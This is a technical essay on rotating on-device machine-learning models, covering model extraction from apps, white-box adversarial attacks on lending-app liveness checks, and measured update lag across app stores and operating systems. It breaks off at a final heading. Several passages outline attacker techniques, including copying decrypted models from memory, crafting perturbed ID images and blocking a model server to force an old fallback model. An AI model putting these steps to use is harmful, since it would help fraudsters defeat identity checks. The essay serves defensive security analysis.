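# Update lag, device fragmentation and rollback as limits on rotating on-device models

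## What is model rotation, and what does it assume about the devices?

Model rotation is the practice of periodically replacing a deployed machine-learning model with one that behaves differently under attack. It is meant to make stolen copies less useful, so that someone who has worked out how to fool last month's model has to start again this month. An operator that runs its model on its own servers can replace it in one place. An on-device model is stored and runs on the user's phone, computer, car or appliance, so the operator has to reach every device that holds a copy (together, the fleet). Some devices install the new version weeks late or never (update lag). Fleets also include different operating-system versions, manufacturers and chips that need separate updates (fragmentation). A device can also return to the old model (rollback), either because the operator withdrew a faulty release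 or because somebody deliberately restored the old file.

In a lending app, for example, the applicant photographs an identity card and records a short video of their face. One model on the phone reads the card, another judges whether the camera is looking at a live person or a picture of one (liveness detection), and a third compares the face with the photo on the card. Such apps are common. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) found more than 100 banking and loan apps with on-device models, and liveness detection in 872 of the 1,468 apps it identified as running any model on the phone. Running the check on the phone saves the operator server costs, works without a connection and keeps the user's images off the network. It also gives a copy of the models to everyone who installs the app, including applicants with forged cards.

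### From a copy to an attack

Extraction means obtaining a working copy of a model's weights from a device or an app package. If the model is unencrypted, the attacker can simply download the app, unpack it and find the model as a file in a recognisable format. If the developer has encrypted the file, the app still has to decrypt it before the phone can run the model, so the attacker runs the app on their own phone and copies the model from memory. Sun and colleagues recovered decrypted models this way from a loan app that encrypted each model and then encrypted the archive containing them. The attacker needs no access to anyone else's device, and the operator has no obvious way of noticing the extraction.

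What the attacker gains is the ability to calculate. A neural network is a function *f* with fixed weights *w*, and its training minimised a loss *L*, a number that measures how wrong the output is. Training asks how *L* changes when the weights change. With the weights in hand, the attacker can ask instead how *L* changes when the input changes, and then look for a small alteration δ to an image *x* with correct label *y* that makes the answer as wrong as possible:

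maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + δ; *w*), *y*), with no pixel value in δ larger than ε.

The gradient of *L* with respect to *x* gives the direction in which to change each pixel. An attack computed this way, with full access to the weights, is a white-box attack. In the lending app, it might produce a picture of a forged card that looks ordinary to a person and that the model classifies as genuine. Without the weights, the attacker has to run the model on many inputs and infer the direction from its outputs, which is slower and less reliable.

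Mobile formats are one obstacle, because they contain only what a phone needs to run the model and leave out what is needed to compute gradients. That obstacle has mostly gone. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for mobile models, describes tools that rebuild such models in a form that supports gradients.

### How often shipped models have fallen

The evidence is direct, because researchers extracted models from real apps, but much of it is old. Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores, searched the packages for machine-learning libraries and model files, and measured the randomness of each file's bytes to tell encrypted models from plain ones. Of the 1,468 apps with on-device models, 602 (41%) shipped them with no encryption. The researchers then tried to copy models from memory in 82 apps that appeared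 to use encryption. They got the machine-learning feature to start in 29 and recovered a model from 18. The paper reports this as 66%, although 18 of 29 is 62%. In many of the other apps, the feature didn't start for reasons unrelated to model protection, such as the app requiring a local bank account or a regional phone number.

Developers buy models from the same few suppliers, so 347 apps used those 18 models with the same protection. One liveness model was in 81 apps. To rotate it, the supplier would have needed the developers of all 81 apps to ship the replacement.

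In *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested whether models taken from apps could then be fooled. They obtained 245 distinct models from 62,583 apps collected between May 2020 and October 2021, including 23 for face recognition and 14 for identity cards. They counted a model as defeated if a single attack method could fool it on 80% of the test samples, and in the main comparison they let no pixel value change by more than 16 steps out of 255. Existing attack tools, applied directly, defeated 16 models (6.53%). When the researchers added software that reads the app's code to work out what input the model expects and what its outputs mean, the number rose to 116 (47.35%).

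Only 21 of the 245 models could be attacked with the standard methods without adaptation, and 16 of those attacks succeeded. For most of the other models, the tools could not determine how to supply input. The 6.53% success rate across all 245 models is therefore not a sign of robustness, since an attacker has to overcome the input problem only once per app.

The two studies' results on encryption are closer than they look. Deng and colleagues recovered models from 13 of 70 protected apps (19%), against 241 of 246 unprotected ones, and took this as evidence that protection works. Sun and colleagues' recovery rate is 22% if one counts all 82 apps they tried, and not only the 29 in which the feature ran. So a fairly simple automated attempt recovered the model from about one protected app in five. Someone who spends a fortnight working by hand on one lending app should do better than a script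 working through dozens.

Both collections are now old, and newer studies count different things, so there is no clear trend. A later tool called DeMistify extracts models from apps automatically and got 82.73% of them to run, according to *NeuroDeX* (2025), a paper on decompiling neural networks. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) extracted and fooled the classifier an Android service uses to detect nude images. All three work for the AI-security firm Skyld AI, which benefits if the problem looks serious. The closest large-scale successor covers Apple's own system models rather than apps from a store. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,137 model files and bundles from Apple system images and devices and report readable weights in 368 of them. Their test for "readable" was generous, and a stricter one would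 remove 43 of the 281 separate weight files behind that count. Still, the evidence suggests that an operator should assume a capable attacker can get the model soon after release.

### What rotation needs in order to work

If copies will leak anyway, replacing the model looks attractive because it does not depend on keeping a secret on hardware the attacker owns. The idea is also neglected for phones. Huang and colleagues sort the defences for mobile models into obfuscation, authorisation (the model works only inside the right app), isolated hardware and watermarking, and do not include rotation. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 papers and finds that roughly a third of the attack literature concerns inputs crafted to fool a model, but that no defence paper addresses them. Huang and colleagues credit obfuscation with some help against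 such inputs. The closest research treats replacement as a response to a breach. *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the owner notices the leak and retires the old version at once.

There is also little sign that vendors routinely rotate models. Agyemang and colleagues took six spam-filter files for text messages from an iPhone X running iOS 16.7. Four of them were byte-for-byte identical to files on a virtual test device running iOS 26.1. An attack developed against one of those four files on the old phone would work unchanged against the same file on the newer system. Four files are a small sample, and Apple may never have meant to rotate them.

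Rotation protects the lending app only if the old model is removed from the phones, the new model resists attacks built on the old one, and the attacker needs time to build attacks that work on the new one.

Rotation requires the old model to be removed from use, which a server operator hardly has to think about. On phones, removal depends on the update lag, *D*, which is the number of days between a version's release and its installation on a given device. A laggard device still runs a version the operator has replaced, so every attack built on that version still works there. Rotation can only remove the old model from places where its output matters, and the attacker still keeps a copy.

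Resistance depends on transfer, the success on one model of an attack built against another. If most of the doctored card images that fool version 1 also fool version 2, the update gives the lender little protection. Deng and colleagues provide a rough indication of how transfer behaves in the field. Where they could not get a model's gradients, they trained a stand-in from its answers, attacked the stand-in and tried the results on the original. This defeated 12 of the 68 models for which they report it. Transfer between versions is probably more common than that, because an earlier version of the same model, trained by the same people on much the same data, is likely to be a far better stand-in than one built from outside. The operator therefore has to design the new version to respond differently to attacks, and retraining alone may not achieve that.

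Extraction time, written *E*, is the number of days between a version's release and an attacker having a working attack on it. Deng and colleagues timed their system at 9.58 minutes per model for white-box attacks: 1.25 minutes to find and extract the model, 5.60 to work out its inputs and outputs, and 2.73 to generate the altured images. This counts only computer time for a finished tool, and leaves out the months of writing the tool, the protected apps on which extraction failed, and the work of turning an image file into a printed card that fools a camera under shop lighting. *E* could well be under a day for an unencrypted model in a common format. For a model with custom encryption, it might be weeks, or the attacker might give up.

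None of these studies followed the same app through successive versions, but an attacker can presumably extract later versions faster. The attacker already knows where the file is, how the app decrypts it and what the outputs mean, and this knowledge still applies unless the operator changes the packaging along with the weights. So *E* probably shrinks with each rotation, while nothing makes *D* shrink with it. A phone benefits from a new version only between the day it installs it and the day the attacker extracts it. That is at most *E* − *D* days, and if *D* is larger than *E*, the phone gets no benefit from the rotation.

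### The outsider and the device owner

How much a lagging phone matters depends on who is attacking. Suppose a shop uses the same app on its own phone to check customers' identity cards. A customer with a forged card is an outsider, attacking a device that belongs to someone else. They can take apart their own copy of the app at home, but in the shop they control only what they show the camera. Deng and colleagues assume this kind of attacker, who can tamper freely with their own phone but can only send crafted inputs to the victim's.

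Huang and colleagues regard control over another user's inputs as a strong and less practical assumption, since people normally choose what to input to their own phones. That is fair for many apps, but not for the shop counter or for models that process incoming messages. Agyemang and colleagues rank a remote sender of texts and media as the weakest attacker they consider, but also the most important one for features such as spam filtering.

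After a rotation, an outsider with an attack on the old model needs to find a shop whose phone still runs it. They usually cannot see which version a phone runs, so they have to try several shops or find some way to tell. Each phone that updates reduces the risk from this attacker, and the share of the old risk that remains is roughly the share of phones that have not updated.

Unlike the shop's customer, the loan applicant owns the phone that runs the model. An owner who wants to fool the model can refuse the update or reinstall an old package. Reinstalling is a rollback attack if the device accepts an older version that is genuine and correctly signed. If 99 phones in 100 have moved to the new model, the customer is unlikely to encounter the old one, but the applicant's chance of using it is unaffected.

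A person with full control of the phone could alter the app to report a pass instead of fooling the model. Deng and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a user wants to get a nude image past an app's filter. They think uploading an altered image is more practical than disabling the filter, because the server or the recipient may run a detector too, and because many apps check whether someone has modified them. The same applies to lending if the lender examines the photo again on its server or checks the app for tampering. A lender that does neither has a larger problem than a stale model, and rotation will not fix it. The applicant still needs the lender to grant the loan, so the lender's server can reject any result from an old version, provided it can establish which version the phone really ran.

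## How does a new model reach a device, and what can hold it up?

A lender that has trained a new liveness model still has to get the file onto its customers' phones. The delivery route determines whether the lender, an app store, the maker of the operating system or the phone's owner controls the timing. The old file may disappear at once, after a few days or not at all. The evidence here is developer documentation from Google, Apple and Microsoft, which deals directly with models. It describes how delivery should work, but not how long it takes on real phones.

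### Models that travel with an app release

The simplest route is to put the model inside the app package. *THEMIS* (2025), a paper on protecting on-device models, describes the steps for TensorFlow Lite, the most widely used mobile format. The developer trains a model or takes an existing one, converts it to that format, builds it into the app and publishes the package in a store. To replace the model, the developer publishes a new version of the app. The phone replaces the old model with the new one when it installs the update.

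File size is rarely an obstacle to delivering a new model. *Automation Slicing and Testing for in-App Deep Learning Models* (2022) examined 3,064 popular Android apps that contained models. The median model was 396 KB, and about 90% were under 3 MB.

Many of those models came inside a software development kit (SDK), which is ready-made code that an app developer gets from a supplier. The same study found that apps with different versions of a supplier's SDK carried different versions of its models. This lengthens the update lag. If the supplier's release starts the clock, then

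*D* = *a* + *b* + *c*,

where *a* is the time the app developer takes to adopt the new SDK, *b* the time to publish an app containing it, and *c* the time until the phone installs that app. The supplier controls none of the three. For the liveness model that Sun and colleagues found in 81 apps, *a* and *b* would differ from app to app.

Google Play also lets developers put models into AI packs, which are packaged separately within an app release. Google's *Play for On-device AI (beta)* offers three kinds of delivery. An install-time pack arrives with the app, a fast-follow pack downloads automatically after the app is installed, and an on-demand pack downloads when the app requests it. Google updates AI packs together with the app's code, so a developer who wants to rotate the model every month has to publish an app release every month.

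Fast-follow and on-demand packs add a second wait, because the user may open the updated app before the new model has arrived. If the phone is not on Wi-Fi, a download over 200 MB does not start until the user agrees to use mobile data. A large download also pauses if the phone loses Wi-Fi partway through. Few of the small models just described would reach the 200 MB limit, but language models would. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of adding small language models to a mobile app, lists candidates of 1.6 to 3.9 GB, with download times of 10 to 30 minutes each.

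Play may also ask for confirmation if it doesn't recognise the app, for example because the owner installed it from outside the store. The download doesn't proceed until the user agrees, so a loan applicant who has deliberately installed an old package can keep it by not agreeing.

Apple says its Background Assets system lets developers update on-device models without updating the main app, and with a faster submission process. Since iOS 26, Apple has also offered a managed form in which the system handles downloads and updates. Developers still have to submit each asset pack to app review, according to Apple's *Background assets*.

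An Apple engineer wrote on the company's developer forum, in *Update latency / propagation time for Apple-hosted Background Assets*, that review typically takes under 24 hours and that an approved asset pack can take another 24 hours to reach all the store's servers. Each device then checks for updates in the background, at a rate that depends on charging, Wi-Fi and how often the person uses the app. So a new model might take two days to become available everywhere, plus an unknown wait before each phone checks for it. That wait could be long for a lending app, which people may open only when they need a loan.

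A developer who can't wait for the background check can also publish an app update. Packs marked "essential" always download immediately after the app or its update, according to another developer-forum thread, *Some questions about how to use the Background Assets capability on iOS*. Developers now have to clear out old content themselves, according to *On Demand Resources Is Deprecated*, a blog post about moving from Apple's earlier system.

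### Files the app fetches, and the model it falls back on

An app can also download models directly from the developer's own server, without going through an app store or app review. ContextSDK, a company that says its models run on more than 25 million devices, has published sample code for doing this on iPhones. The app regularly checks a server for the address of the newest model. If the phone doesn't have that file, the app downloads it, compiles it for the phone's hardware and deletes the other downloaded models. The phone needs a connection, and the developer decides what triggers the check.

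Bandwidth for a small model costs very little. ContextSDK calculates that sending a 1 MB file to 5 million users costs about $450 with Amazon's storage service and less than $2 with a cheaper host. At the same Amazon price, sending a 4 GB language model to the same number of users would cost about $1.8 million per release, so developers who rotate large models often need a cheap host or a platform that pays for delivery.

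This route still depends partly on app updates. A newer version of the app may give the model inputs that an older version doesn't collect, so ContextSDK's server sends each phone the latest model that its installed version supports. An operator that rotates models for security would have to keep making new models for old versions of its app, or stop replacing the model for users who haven't updated.

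ContextSDK recommends shipping a base model in the app's binary, in addition to the downloaded one, so that the app works immediately after installation, even without a connection. When the app needs a model, the code tries to load the downloaded file. If the file is missing or doesn't load, the code uses the base model without showing an error.

A device that never connects to the model server, or on which every download fails, therefore keeps running the base model for as long as the app stays installed. The clean-up code deletes only downloaded files, so the base model remains even on phones that are fully up to date. The developer can replace it only through an app release. Suppose the lender sends out a new liveness model every week but last updated its app six months ago. Every phone still contains the six-month-old model, and so does every copy of the app that an attacker downloads.

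An applicant who owns the phone could get the old model back, without forging a signature or reinstalling anything, by blocking the model server's address while letting the loan application through. The lender could stop the app from running on the base model, but then a newly installed app could not run the check offline.

The sample code also gives model files random names, so the phone can't determine which is newer, and it loads whichever comes first in reverse alphabetical order. This works only while the clean-up leaves a single downloaded file. ContextSDK presents the code as a simplified demonstration, and a production app may well keep better records.

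### Models that belong to the platform

The platform supplies some models, so the app developer doesn't have to deliver them. Google's *ML Kit model installation paths on Android* lists several arrangements for ML Kit, a set of ready-made models for tasks such as face detection and text recognition. If the developer chooses the "unbundled" version of a model, Google Play services downloads it, shares it between apps and updates it automatically when Google releases a new one. The "bundled" version is part of the app and changes only when the app is updated. Some ML Kit models download on demand, but the developer still has to update the app to change them.

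Unbundled delivery is convenient for a lender that uses Google's face detector, but it doesn't help the lender rotate its own liveness model, because Google decides what to release and when.

Google updates Gemini Nano, its small language model, differently on phones and in browsers. On Android, the model runs in AICore, a system service that Google's *Gemini Nano* says keeps it up to date. AICore is available from Android 14 and updates models in the background. Google's *About Android AICore* says the phone keeps both the old and new versions for up to three days so that it can revert immediately if the new one causes an error. The news site 9to5Google covered this explanation in May 2026 in *Google explains why Android AICore occasionally takes up more storage*.

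On these phones, an update installs the new model but leaves the one it was meant to retire in place for up to three days. Google describes reverting to the old model as something the phone does after an error (an operational rollback), which doesn't mean a user could trigger it.

Chrome checks for a new Gemini Nano when the browser starts, according to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025). It keeps using the current model while it downloads the new one, then switches without a restart. Each update is a complete download, because the weights can differ so much between versions that computing the differences would be slow. Chrome checks daily for small add-on weights that adapt the model to particular tasks. Google could therefore change how the model performs those tasks faster than it could change the base model, although every new base model needs a new set of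 add-ons.

The model file is large, about 4 GB according to 9to5Google (2026), so downloading it depends on free storage. In August 2026, Android Authority reported that Chrome needs about 20 GB of free disk space and an unmetered connection to download the model. Google waives the initial disk check for updates when a model is already installed. If free space later falls too low, Chrome deletes the model and doesn't download it again until a website or extension calls for it. Users have been able to switch the model off since February 2026. Chrome then stops downloading it, according to a Google statement reported in PhoneArena's *Chrome is silently reserving 4GB on your device for no apparent reason*.

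A computer without the model has no old version to attack, so it doesn't count as a laggard device, but it also can't run the local scam detection that Chrome builds on Gemini Nano. A website's code can't query the model's version, although the user can look it up on an internal Chrome page. To reject answers from an old version, a service's developers would have to find another way to identify the version.

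Apple delivers new versions of its on-device language model through operating system updates. Apple's *Foundation Models updates* announced a new model in February 2026 for version 26.4 of the system and another in June 2026 for version 27. A person who puts off the update keeps the old model, and some devices can't install the new system at all. Apple tells developers to maintain separate prompts for each model version if necessary, so it evidently expects several versions to be in use at once.

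On Windows, Phi Silica, Microsoft's small language model for a class of laptops called Copilot+ PCs, has its own updates, which Windows Update installs automatically. Microsoft's release history lists new versions on 25 April, 28 May and 26 June 2025. Updates continued in 2026, including *KB5096568* for Qualcomm machines and *KB5124880* for Intel machines. Both require the latest cumulative Windows update, so a PC that has fallen behind on Windows updates doesn't get the new model either. The 2025 releases were close to a monthly rotation schedule, but Microsoft describes the updates only as improvements or new releases, and nothing suggests that it designs them to defeat earlier attacks.

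In cars, cameras and appliances, the manufacturer often builds the model into the firmware, the software that runs the device. How these models are updated has to be inferred from ordinary software updates. A car may not install an update until its driver has parked and agreed to it, and a camera with no internet connection has to be updated by hand. Many devices have two storage slots for firmware. They write the new version to the spare slot and restart from it, so the previous version stays in place until the next update overwrites it.

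| Route | Who or what starts the update | What it waits for | What happens to the old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| App package | Developer publishes; store or owner installs | Store review, app update | Goes with the old package |
| Play AI pack, install-time | Same as the app | Same as the app | Goes with the old package |
| Play AI pack, fast-follow | Google Play, after installing the app | App update; above 200 MB, Wi-Fi or consent | App can schedule a pack's removal |
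| Play AI pack, on-demand | App requests it | App update and request; above 200 MB, Wi-Fi or consent | App can schedule a pack's removal |
| Apple Background Assets | Phone checks in the background | App review; rate depends on charging, Wi-Fi and app use | Developer has to clear old content |
| App's own download | App checks the developer's server | Connection; a trigger in the app's code | App deletes old downloads; base model stays |
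| Google Play services | Google Play services | Google's release | Shared model stays until the last app using it goes |
| Gemini Nano on Android | AICore | Background update on a supported phone | Stays for up to three days |
| Gemini Nano in Chrome | Chrome, at startup | Browser start, unmetered connection | Chrome stops using it after the switch |
| Apple's language model | Owner updates the system | System update | Changes with the system |
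| Phi Silica on Windows | Windows Update | Latest cumulative Windows update | New version replaces it |
| Firmware | Manufacturer or owner | Often consent and a restart | May stay in the spare slot |

### How often apps change their models

A fast route helps only if developers use it. *Smart at what cost?* (Almeida, Laskaridis and colleagues, 2021) examined the most popular free apps on Google Play on 14 February 2020 and again on 4 April 2021, and the number of models found rose from 821 to 1,666. All the models identified were in the main app package, with none in the extra files that Google Play could deliver after installation. The researchers also repeated the download while posing as a phone three Android generations older, and found no sign that developers tailored models to particular devices.

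In those apps, replacing the model meant updating the app. However, the study did not track downloads from developers' own servers and could not recognise encrypted models. Of the 377 apps with machine-learning libraries in the second snapshot, 35 yielded no model, and some of those may have fetched one later. The study is also dated, since it predates Gemini Nano and Apple's managed asset packs. The doubling in the number of models does not measure rotation, because it counts the models in the store rather than how often each app replaced its own.

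Li, Dang and colleagues (2022) came closer to measuring that in *An Empirical Study of AI Techniques in Mobile Applications*. They used AndroZoo, a research archive that holds successive versions of Android apps, and compared fingerprints of the model files from one version to the next. Of 23,466 apps, 4,818 had been updated, and 2,225 had changed a model, which is 46% of the updated apps and 9.5% of all the apps.

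The true share is probably higher, since an archive can miss versions and this method can't detect models delivered outside the package. But a changed fingerprint shows only that the file is different. Converting the same model with a newer tool may produce a new file that is still vulnerable to an old attack.

The same study found that 80.3% of AI apps had no more than five updates and only 4.3% had more than 20. An app that rotated its model monthly through the app package would need 24 releases in two years, which would put it in that 4.3%. The figures are old, since the study's data on machine-learning frameworks stop in 2021, and they include many obscure apps that their developers may have abandoned. A lender with a fraud problem has more reason to publish updates than most of these developers. Even so, most developers would have to change how they work before they could rotate models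 on a schedule.

### When other software depends on the old model

An operator may also have to keep an old model running because of its past outputs. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) argue this in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*. They had full access to the internals of the machine-learning systems they examined, which had millions of users. Code that processes a model's outputs often expects them to follow a particular distribution. If the system also relies on stored outputs, the operator has to run the old model alongside the new one until the new one has processed enough data, and can't adapt the surrounding code until then. The researchers conclude that this prevents quick fixes and that exploitable weaknesses in models often persist for long periods.

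This could happen with the lending app's face-comparison model. Such a model typically turns a face into a list of numbers and measures how close two lists are. If the lender stored only the numbers from a customer's first application, it can't reliably compare them with numbers from a retrained model, so it has to ask the customer for a new photo or keep using the old model. A lender that kept the original photos can run them through the new model, but keeping them gives customers less privacy.

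Evtimov and colleagues don't name the systems or say how long the delays lasted, and their account is not specific to models on phones. The problem should be smaller for a liveness check that stores only a pass or fail result. It is most serious when the lender keeps a model's outputs and compares them over time, as with face templates or fraud scores.

They suggest leaving the classifier unchanged and putting separate defences in front of it, which the operator can replace quickly when a new attack appears. The lender would then rotate a small model that screens out doctored images and keep the same face-comparison model. But on a phone, the screening model has to arrive by one of the same routes, and an attacker can extract it in the same way. An attack on the face-comparison model would also keep working for as long as that model stayed in use, so the screening model would have to stop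 it every time.

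## How many devices lag behind, and by how long?

There seems to be no published study that measures how long a new model takes to reach the devices in a fleet, so an operator has to infer the lag from studies of app and operating system updates, which are the only evidence used here.

About half of the devices that use an app usually get its new version within roughly a week. The next quarter takes from a few more days to a couple of months, depending mostly on the platform. The last tenth often takes five months or more, and some devices never update.

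### Reading an adoption curve

Suppose the lender releases version 2 of its app on day 0 and counts each day how many phones still run version 1 or anything older. The share still waiting after *t* days is

*S*(*t*) = the share of devices with *D* > *t*.

*S* starts at 1 and falls as phones update. If *S*(30) = 0.2, one phone in five has not updated after a month. Cumulative adoption, 1 − *S*(*t*), is the share of devices that run version 2 or anything newer.

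Many published charts show the share of devices on exactly one version. That share rises after a release and falls when the next version replaces it, so an operator can't use it to work out how many old copies remain. *Who's left behind?* (Rula, Richter and colleagues, 2020) plots both this share and cumulative adoption, which also counts later versions, for one version of the Chrome browser on Android. The version accounted for half of Chrome's requests eight days after its release and peaked at 63% on day 31, then declined as its successor replaced it. Cumulative adoption reached 75% after about 81 days and 90% after 423. A small share of requests still came from older versions when the measurements ended, about three years later.

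In the notation above, *S*(8) is about 0.5, *S*(81) is 0.25 and *S*(423) is 0.1. The median lag is about a week, but the mean is much longer. Since *S* only falls, the mean is at least

8 × 0.5 + (81 − 8) × 0.25 + (423 − 81) × 0.1 ≈ 56 days,

or seven times the median. An operator that plans around the typical phone will badly underestimate how long the old model stays in use.

Rula and colleagues also use a third measure, "days behind", which is the number of days since the release of the first version newer than the one on the phone. A phone with the latest version is 0 days behind. Researchers can work out days behind from a single day's records. A phone that is 100 days behind still hasn't been updated, so its eventual *D* will be more than 100 days.

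### How fast app updates spread

The most detailed figures come from a content delivery network, a company that keeps copies of other companies' web content on servers around the world. Apps that fetch content from it usually send a line of text naming the app, its version and the operating system. Rula and colleagues sampled about one request in 4,000 from April 2016 to January 2020 and tracked some 35,000 applications. They had no list of release dates, so they generally treated a version as released on the first day it made up more than 1% of its app's requests. They checked 540 of these dates against published ones, and 74% were within two days. If a developer releases an update to a few users first, this method dates the release a little late and makes the lag look shorter than it is.

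Adoption speed depended heavily on the platform. The table shows roughly how many days 80% of applications on each platform took to reach a given level of cumulative adoption.

| Platform | 50% adoption | 75% adoption | 90% adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 4 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| iOS | 8 | 12 | 100 |
| Windows | 8 | 12 | 100 to 300 |
| Android | 8 | 50 | 100 to 300 |
| Mac | More than 20 | 100 | 300 |

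The first half of Android devices updated about as quickly as the first half of iPhones, but the median app took 4 days to reach 75% of devices on iOS and 38 days on Android. Both systems offered automatic updates throughout the study. The researchers suggest that Android's fragmentation may slow apps as well as system updates, and that developers may release updates at different times in stores other than Google Play.

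The PlayStation figures show that a fleet can update almost completely within days. For 65% of the console's applications, cumulative adoption reached 90% after one day. The console downloads updates while nobody is using it, and many online games require the latest version.

Across all platforms, 79% of versions reached 90% cumulative adoption. Half of those took 145 days or more, and a tenth took more than 383 days. Some of the other 21% may have been released too close to the end of the study to reach 90%.

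On 1 January 2020, about 60% of requests came from the latest version of the application, 20% from versions at least 100 days behind and 10% from versions more than 400 days behind. On some platforms, up to 25% of requests came from versions more than 100 days behind and 16% from versions more than 300 days behind. Outdated versions were most common on Android and the Mac, while on iOS the share of requests from versions more than 100 days behind stayed below 15%. The share of outdated requests rose over the study.

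For Chrome on Android, 22% of requests came from versions more than 30 days behind and 6% from versions more than 300 days behind. The Chrome curve above shows a larger share of very old versions in late 2017, when a tenth of requests came from versions more than 400 days behind, so that share evidently varied over time. If the lender put a new model in each monthly app release and its customers updated like Chrome users, about a fifth of its traffic would come from phones using a model the lender had replaced more than a month earlier.

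### Requests, phones and people

Those percentages count requests, and a busy phone sends more requests than an idle one. If *s* is the true share of laggard devices, and each sends *r* requests for every one that an up-to-date device sends, their share of requests is

*q* = *sr* / (*sr* + 1 − *s*).

Suppose three in ten phones lag behind. If they send half as many requests as the others, they account for 18% of requests. If they send twice as many, they account for 46%. The first case seems more likely, because people probably use old and spare phones less, but the logs aren't enough to confirm this. Rula and colleagues call their percentages rough approximations of the share of devices.

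A device that stays offline sends no requests, so it is missing from these logs even though its model still works. A shop could check identity cards every day on a phone that almost never appears in them. The logs also record the app's version rather than the model's, and the two can differ when an app downloads models separately.

Lin (2021), in *Understanding Diffusion of Recurrent Innovations*, avoids the problem of busy phones by using data that follow individual users. The data come from a Chinese company whose code is in many Android apps, and cover 17.1 million users and 217,285 apps between August 2018 and June 2019. Most of the existing users who adopted a new version did so within days. However, for about 90% of versions, more than 20% of the users were what Lin calls "preservers", who keep a version for a long time, or indefinitely, after newer ones come out.

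That figure is probably higher than the number of lagging devices still in use. In the paper's adoption charts, a user's version on a given day is the one from their most recent session, so someone who has deleted the app or stopped using it still counts as a user of the last version they opened. If preservers are counted the same way, the figure includes many people who no longer use the app.

Lin also found that some people installed an old version for the first time after a newer one was available. Others, the "retro-adopters", went back to an earlier version after using a later one. They were rare, and only about 0.5% of versions had more than 20% retro-adopters. The data don't show why they went back, though a buggy update is a more likely reason than fraud. An old model can therefore reappear on a phone that had already replaced it, even when no one intends an attack.

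Part of the lag comes from users' choices. In a survey reported in *Release Practices for Mobile Apps* (2019), 41% of app users said they allowed automatic updates for only some apps, and 14.1% said they never allowed them. Of these two groups combined, 45.6%, or about a quarter of everyone surveyed, said they updated less than once a month. These figures are self-reported, but they fit the logs reasonably well and suggest that a monthly rotation would be too fast for a sizeable minority even if every download worked.

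The app data are all more than six years old, and automatic updating may have improved since. An operator with server logs could easily get a better estimate for its own app.

### How long operating-system updates take

Models that come with the operating system, such as Apple's language model, have the same update lag as the system. A lending app doesn't need the phone's manufacturer or mobile carrier to approve its releases, so for a model packaged in an app, the operating system figures are at best a rough upper limit on the lag.

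Google publishes Android security fixes in a bulletin, the manufacturer builds and tests an update for each of its models, and the carrier often tests it again. *Deploying Android Security Updates* (Jones, Yen and colleagues, 2020) compared Google's bulletins from August 2015 to December 2019 with update announcements from the four largest US carriers, covering 274 models. The median delay at the manufacturer and carrier was 24 days, and it hardly changed in four years. The delay also depended on the combination of manufacturer and carrier. For example, Motorola phones waited a median of 10 days on T-Mobile and 37 on AT&T.

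Records from a US social network in 2019 show when the updates reached people's phones, because its app reported each phone's software build. The new build first appeared a median of another 11 days after the carrier's announcement, and about 70% of the observed updates had arrived by day 14. Phone owners probably caused little of this delay, since carriers seem to release updates in batches over about two weeks and these users opened the app only every six days on average.

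The 11-day median almost certainly understates the lag across the whole fleet. Jones and colleagues timed only the updates they observed, so phones that never updated didn't affect the median. They also matched each update to the carrier's most recent announcement before it. If a phone skipped the May update and installed the June one, they measured the delay from the June announcement. They included only phones that used the app at least once a month for more than ten months of the year, which leaves out rarely used phones. Three-quarters of the phones they matched to carriers were Samsungs, some of which changed their build name only with a new version of Android, so the records would have missed many of their security updates.

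The two medians together suggest a wait of about five weeks, although adding medians gives only a rough estimate. Many phones also never got a given month's update. The average model received only about 35% of the monthly updates it could have had, so a fix often had to wait for a later release.

*50 Shades of Support* (Acar, Tuncay and colleagues, 2024) draws on about 367,000 update records from 2014 to 2023 for 599 Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo and Google devices. The records cover phones at every stage of support, whereas earlier studies concentrated on expensive models or short periods. However, about 97% of the records are Samsung's, so the total reflects Samsung much more than Android as a whole.

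Samsung typically moves a phone from monthly to quarterly and then to twice-yearly support as it gets older. The average delay between Google's patch date and Samsung's release was 25 days under monthly support, 42 under quarterly and 62 under twice-yearly (the paper's introduction gives 24, 41 and 63). For some models that Samsung still listed as supported, it reached 300 days. Xiaomi averaged 32 days and Oppo 35, while Google's Pixel phones received their monthly updates without delay. One of the paper's authors works at Google, but the Pixel result isn't surprising, since Google prepares the patches and has few models to test.

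The paper also gives an average delay of 140 days for all Samsung devices, but 211 of the 256 devices in that calculation averaged less than 70 days. The overall average is higher because Samsung assigned some patch levels from 2016 and 2017 in bulk about 2,000 days later. All these figures measure the delay until the manufacturer releases an update, so they exclude any further wait before the phone installs it.

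*Unveiling the Global Landscape of Android Security Updates* (Deng, Acar and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with several of the same authors, extends the records to 2024 and adds two manufacturers. It analyses 567,000 records for 904 devices from six manufacturers in 98 countries, and again finds notable differences in update timing between manufacturers, types of device and regions.

Company phones have a different pattern. A 2024 Microsoft analysis used January data from millions of Android devices that employers manage through its Intune service. For 61 of the 100 most common models, the newest available patch was no more than a month old. But for 32 models, the median device was at least two months behind its model's newest patch, and for six it was at least ten months behind. At least three of those six were models for commercial use, and Microsoft suspects that businesses were controlling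 updates carefully to avoid disrupting their work. A shop that checks identity cards on its own devices might do the same. Microsoft warns that its sample does not represent Android phones in general.

Later measurements may not be directly comparable with these. Google published a security bulletin every month for a decade, and both Jones and Acar measured delays from that schedule. In September 2025, Android Authority's *Google wants to make Android phones safer* reported that Google had switched to a "risk-based" approach to security updates.

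An app update avoids most of this chain, so it usually arrives sooner. For most Android apps, an update reached half of the devices in about a week, whereas a system update spent more than three weeks with the manufacturer and carrier before most phones could install it. The gap is smaller for the slowest devices, because even app updates could take most of a year to reach the last tenth of Android devices.

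### Who is left behind

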